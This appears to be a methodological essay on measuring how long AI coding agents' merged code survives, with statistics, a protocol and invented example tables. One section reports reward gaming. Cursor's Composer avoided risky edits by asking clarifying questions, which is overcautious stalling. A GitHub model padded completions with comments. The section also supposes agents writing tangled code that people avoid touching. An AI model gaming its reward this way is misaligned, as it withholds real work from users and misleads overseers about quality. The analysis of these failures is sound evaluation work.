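The two agents with high merge rates have the fewest reversions. But four agents from two different samples are weak evidence, and of the top two, the one with the higher merge rate has more reversions. Amplifying also warns that a high merge rate with little review means that the agent merged its own work. Projects in the AIDev data accepted agent PRs less often than human ones, but the agent code they merged lasted about as long as human code or longer. Even if merge rates ranked agents perfectly by how long their code lasts, a team couldn't use them to work out how many fixes to plan for.

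Researchers can measure failures that surface within months soon enough for the results to matter, even if the model version that produced them has been replaced. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, so no 90-day curve will describe one such version while people are still using it. But buyers choose a product rather than a version, and its maker could publish a 90-day figure for each quarter's outputs. Period analysis makes the curve more current, but not enough to measure security holes that stay hidden for years while the model is still in use.

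The claim that researchers can trace a late failure to the output is the weakest of the four, because survival also depends on the maintainers. Comparisons within projects control for how maintainers treat all code, but not for how they treat agent code in particular, such as inspecting it harder after the merge or leaving it alone because nobody understands it. To account for that, a study has to record why each output ended and check those labels. Rahman and colleagues cite a well-known study of programming languages in which 36% of the commits that keywords had marked as bug fixes were something else. A re-analysis that allowed for such errors and for differences between projects cut the number of languages associated with defects from 11 to 4.

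### Code that people avoid touching

An agent rewarded for code that survives could increase its reward by making fewer mistakes, or by writing code that people would rather not touch, such as a tangled 600-line function. In a milder case, Cursor based part of Composer's reward on the edits it made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed in their monitoring that it was editing less, and changed the reward. An early version of GitHub's completion model learned to write long completions with too many comments. Comments rarely break anything, so a count of surviving lines would have rewarded them.

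Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when real users supply the reward, because users trying to get work done will complain about a cheat that a benchmark would score highly. The argument is fair for failures that users can see. But most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour, too soon for users to discover that a function will be hard to change months later.

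An evaluation can reduce the reward for such tricks. It should count every task it assigned, including those the agent declined or answered with a question, so that excessive caution lowers the pass rate. The event should be a defect rather than any edit, so that the agent gains nothing by discouraging ordinary edits. Running later tests on a sample of old outputs, whether or not anyone has edited them, will find some of the faults that nobody dared to fix. The company should also keep at least one published measure out of the training reward.

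### Which number to put first

Evaluations should estimate the hazard but usually shouldn't report it as the headline figure. A rate such as "fourteen defects a month per 1,000 outputs that haven't had one yet" needs explaining every time, and a single hazard ratio doesn't show any change with age.

An evaluation should report cumulative incidence at a few fixed ages, because most people want to know how many of the outputs they accept today will have gone wrong by some date. If a team merges 500 agent PRs a quarter, 8% of them need a fix within 180 days and each fix takes six hours, the team should set aside 240 hours to fix that quarter's PRs. Incidence is also easy to compare between studies if they use the same ages and events. Kraishan already reports reversions this way, with a 90-day rate and a 95% interval for each agent.

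Hazard by age band helps with decisions about outputs that have already reached some age. A maintainer can use it to decide when to inspect merged code again, or whether a function that has lasted three months is safe to build on. It is also better for comparing the quality of two agents when developers replace one agent's outputs faster than the other's.

Restricted mean survival time suits outputs that provide value each day they work, such as a script that monitors a server. A script that fails on day 170 has been far more useful than one that fails on day 2, but incidence at 180 days counts both equally as failures. When outputs can end in several ways, the equivalent measure is the average number of days lost to defects, which is the area under the cumulative incidence curve for defects. Very different patterns of failure can produce the same average.

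A general evaluation should report cumulative incidence at 30, 90 and 180 days first, followed by the hazards by age band. Days lost can go third, or first if the outputs deliver value continuously.

### Where a pass rate is enough

A pass rate is enough for an output that won't be used again. If an agent writes a script to convert one spreadsheet, and the user checks the result and deletes the script, the script has no later failures to track.

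The same is true when the check at delivery covers everything that could matter. A computer-checked proof of the right theorem, for example, won't fail months later. Few outputs can be checked this completely, and ordinary unit tests cover much less.

A large difference in pass rates can also make a difference in late failure rates irrelevant. Suppose one agent passes 60% of the time and 4% of its accepted outputs fail within six months, while another passes 30% of the time and only 2% fail. Out of 100 tasks, the first agent delivers about 58 outputs that last six months and the second about 29. Unless a late failure is very expensive, the pass rate is enough to choose between them. Developers who compare several versions of a model in a day also have to rely on a quick check.

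### The protocol in order

Gurov's paper ends with a checklist of ten pitfalls, and a later paper by Rahman and colleagues ends with ten recommendations. The steps below combine the two lists in the order a study would need them.

1. Write down which endings count as the event, which compete with it, and how to classify mixed cases. Deposit the document somewhere that records the date. Gurov set success thresholds for his prediction models before training them, but he has no timestamp to confirm this. For one outcome he also replaced the main measure after seeing a result that his own thresholds called weak. He discloses both, but a reader has to take his word for the order of events.

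2. Choose the unit and the clock. For code, say how the software follows lines that move or change, and check a sample of its decisions by hand. State what starts the clock, such as the merge.

3. Set the closing date, the minimum follow-up and the ages to report. No reported age should exceed the minimum unless the analysis allows for censoring. List what the minimum excludes, because it may remove one very large PR or most of one agent's work.

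4. Choose a comparison group from the same projects and the same months, with similar tasks if possible. Say how many projects contain both kinds of output. Give each group's pass rate too, since reviewers may have screened one group harder.

5. Decide what counts once, and cluster the standard errors by project. For code, report results per line and per PR side by side, with the share of lines that the largest PRs hold. Clustering is the step that researchers most often skip. Ten of the 22 studies that Gurov reviewed compared groups with tests that treat every piece of code as independent, and none of the 22 clustered. Of the five published studies of merged agent code that Rahman and colleagues compared, only Xia and Miller's reports clustering by repository.

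6. At every reported age, print the number of outputs still at risk in each group and the number of events so far. Add the smallest difference that the study could reliably have detected, so that nobody reads "no difference found" as "equal".

7. Repeat the analysis with choices that a critic would make, such as a second tracker, the other weighting, a stricter event and the largest project left out. A specification curve does this systematically. Rahman and colleagues cite a re-analysis of one published study of software repositories in which fewer than 0.2% of 3,072 defensible analyses reproduced the original result. Label anything added after seeing the data. When Rahman and colleagues added longer observation windows late in their own work, they said so and tested the new results against shuffled labels.

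A small team may find all seven too much. The first, fifth and sixth are cheap and prevent the worst misreadings.

### A specimen for an invented agent

The agent and all the data in these tables are invented. The agent and a group of people worked in the same 24 projects. Each output is a PR, and the study followed every merged PR for 180 days. The event is the first defect that led developers to fix, revert or replace the code. Replacement or deletion for any other reason is the competing event.

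| Invented data | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| PRs submitted | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| PRs merged (pass rate) | 1,200 (60%) | 1,200 (80%) |
| Still at risk on day 30 | 1,140 | 1,134 |
| Still at risk on day 90 | 1,044 | 1,050 |
| Still at risk on day 180 | 912 | 948 |
| Defect by day 30 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Defect by day 90 | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Defect by day 180 | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Ended for another reason by day 180 | 16.0% | 14.5% |
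| Average days lost to defects, out of 180 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

The second table gives the hazard of a defect, per 1,000 outputs at risk per 30-day month.

| Invented data: age | Agent defects | Agent hazard | Human defects | Human hazard | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0–30 | 24 | 20.5 | 36 | 30.8 | 0.66 (0.34–1.30) |
| Days 30–90 | 30 | 13.7 | 24 | 11.0 | 1.25 (0.62–2.51) |
| Days 90–180 | 42 | 14.3 | 18 | 6.0 | 2.38 (1.16–4.89) |

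In the last band, the agent starts with 1,044 outputs at risk and ends with 912, an average of 978 over three months, so the hazard is 42/2,934. The ratios are calculated directly from these rates to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, but a real study would stratify by project. The intervals assume that clustering makes the standard errors 1.3 times as large.

People have a higher pass rate than the agent, 80% to 60%, but the pass rate doesn't show whether or when merged PRs turn out to have defects. The agent's merged PRs have fewer defects than people's in the first month and more after the third. The average days lost are almost the same because the agent's PRs have more defects overall, but the defects appear later. A single hazard ratio for all 180 days would be 1.24, which hides the change from fewer defects to more.

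The difference in defects by day 180 is 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so it could easily be chance. The interval for the last band excludes 1, but a simple correction for testing three bands raises the p-value from 0.018 to 0.053. It would be sensible to wait for another six months of follow-up before concluding that the agent's code ages badly. Someone who rewrites everything within a month needn't wait, because the first row shows no sign that the agent is worse for that purpose.

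The pass rate still belongs in the table. About 55% of the agent's submissions and about 75% of the people's passed review and had no recorded defect within 180 days.

### How many outputs a comparison needs

The power of a survival comparison depends on the number of events, and only indirectly on the number of outputs. The statistician David Schoenfeld derived the usual formula for the number of events needed:

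D = (z₁ + z₂)² / (p(1 − p) × (log HR)²).

Here p is the share of outputs in one of the two groups, and log is the natural logarithm. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, z₂ is 0.84. With equal groups, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the formula becomes D = 31.4 / (log HR)².

Converting a number of events into a number of outputs requires a guess at how common the event is. In Xia and Miller's data, bug fixes had changed 3.35% of lines by 180 days (the average of the agent and human figures).

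| Hazard ratio to detect | Events needed | Independent outputs, if 3.35% have the event |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 66 | about 2,000 |
| 1.5 | 191 | about 5,700 |
| 1.2 | 945 | about 28,200 |

Most companies therefore cannot detect a 20% difference in the hazard on their own. Choosing a more common event or waiting longer helps. The invented study has 174 defects, enough to detect a hazard ratio of about 1.5 if its outputs were independent. With standard errors 1.3 times as large, the smallest detectable ratio rises to about 1.7.

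Clustering can substantially increase the number of events and outputs a study needs. Suppose again that the logarithm of the hazard ratio varies between projects with a standard deviation of 0.5. To detect a ratio of 1.5 with 80% power, the standard error must be no more than log 1.5 / 2.80, or 0.145. With 24 projects, the variation between them contributes 0.5/√24, or 0.102. The squares of the two contributions add, so the events themselves can contribute an error of at most 0.103. With equal groups that error is about 2/√D, where D is the number of events, so the study needs about 380 events and 11,300 outputs, twice the number in the table. With 12 projects or fewer, essentially no number of outputs would be enough.

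### When nothing has failed

Small evaluations often end without a single late failure, and the temptation is to report a rate of zero. The rule of three gives a better answer. If none of n independent outputs has failed, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. It comes from asking how high the probability q could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

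For small q the left side is close to exp(−qn), and −log 0.05 is 3.0, so the limit on q is about 3/n. Gurov uses this kind of limit for his tracking program. He checked 100 recorded deaths by hand and found no false ones, which gives an upper limit of 3% on the share that are false.

If 150 merged PRs go 90 days without a reversion, the true 90-day reversion rate could still be as high as 2%, about seven times the human rate of 2.72 per 1,000 that Greptile reports. An agent would need about 1,100 PRs without a reversion to show that its rate is below the human one.

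The same rule works for a constant hazard if you divide 3 by the total time under observation. For 150 outputs each observed for three months, the upper limit is 3/450, or 0.7% a month. All of this assumes that outputs fail independently. If the 150 PRs came from three projects, and one bad library update would have broken every PR in a project, the true upper limit is much higher.

### What coding tools already publish

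Some companies collect the right data but publish very little of it. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe Cursor's Keep Rate, the share of a set of agent-proposed changes that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals of time. Keep Rate estimates the survival function at those ages, and Cursor uses it to compare versions of its software on real users. Heule and Katz give neither the intervals nor any results. Jackson and colleagues report one result from a similar comparison, a 2.28% rise in the measure "agent edit persists in codebase", but they don't say from what level or after how long. Cursor's public Insights page shows edits per developer, PR sizes, merge rates and benchmark scores per dollar, but not Keep Rate.

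GitHub reports 20% more "accepted and retained characters" for a newer Copilot completion model, but it also doesn't say how old the code was when retention was measured. In *Cursor Profile Should Measure Engineering Outcomes, Not Just Usage*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user asks the company to show what share of AI-generated code still exists after 30, 60 and 90 days.

The most dramatic published figures come from Larridin, a vendor that reports data from one of its customers. Over 90 days, the revert rate was 0.94% for AI-assisted code and 27.8% for human-only code. These figures are a poor basis for choosing an agent. The human rate of 278 per 1,000 is about a hundred times Greptile's, so either this customer is very unusual or "revert" is defined much more broadly there. Data from one customer also can't show how much the gap varies between companies.

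Greptile's leaderboard, updated in April 2026, follows the protocol more closely. It names one event, gives the number of PRs behind each rate (918,263 in all) and includes a human baseline from the same merge window. But reversion is a narrow event. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a 30-day rate of verified fixes to human PRs that is almost nine times Greptile's reversion rate for human PRs. The samples differ, but a ranking by reversions probably leaves out most late defects.

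Time since merge is a bigger problem, because Greptile reports "reverts per 1,000 merged PRs" without saying how long ago the PRs were merged. The share of PRs written entirely by AI grew from 0.86% in February 2025 to 27.6% in April 2026, so the agent PRs in any merge window tend to be newer and have had less time to be reverted. Comparing PRs from the same merge window also doesn't control for differences between projects.

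Some of the differences are too small for the data to confirm. Greptile's rates imply about 39 reversions for Devin and 25 for Cursor. Even if every PR were independent, the 95% intervals would be 2.5 to 4.8 per 1,000 for Devin and 2.2 to 5.0 for Cursor, and both include the human rate. Devin and people together had about 1,875 reversions, but by Schoenfeld's formula the comparison could reliably detect only a ratio of about 1.7 or more, because people wrote 98% of those PRs. The difference is clearer for Codex, which had about 31 reversions and an interval of 0.8 to 1.7, well below the human rate.

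Kraishan's 90-day rates, from PRs in 2024 and 2025, give some support to Greptile's ratios. Projects in Kraishan's study reverted Codex PRs at about half the human rate and Devin PRs at about 1.3 times that rate, while Greptile's ratios are 0.44 and 1.29. Two datasets from different periods are unlikely to agree so closely by chance, but they could share a bias, for instance if developers give Codex easier tasks than they give Devin.
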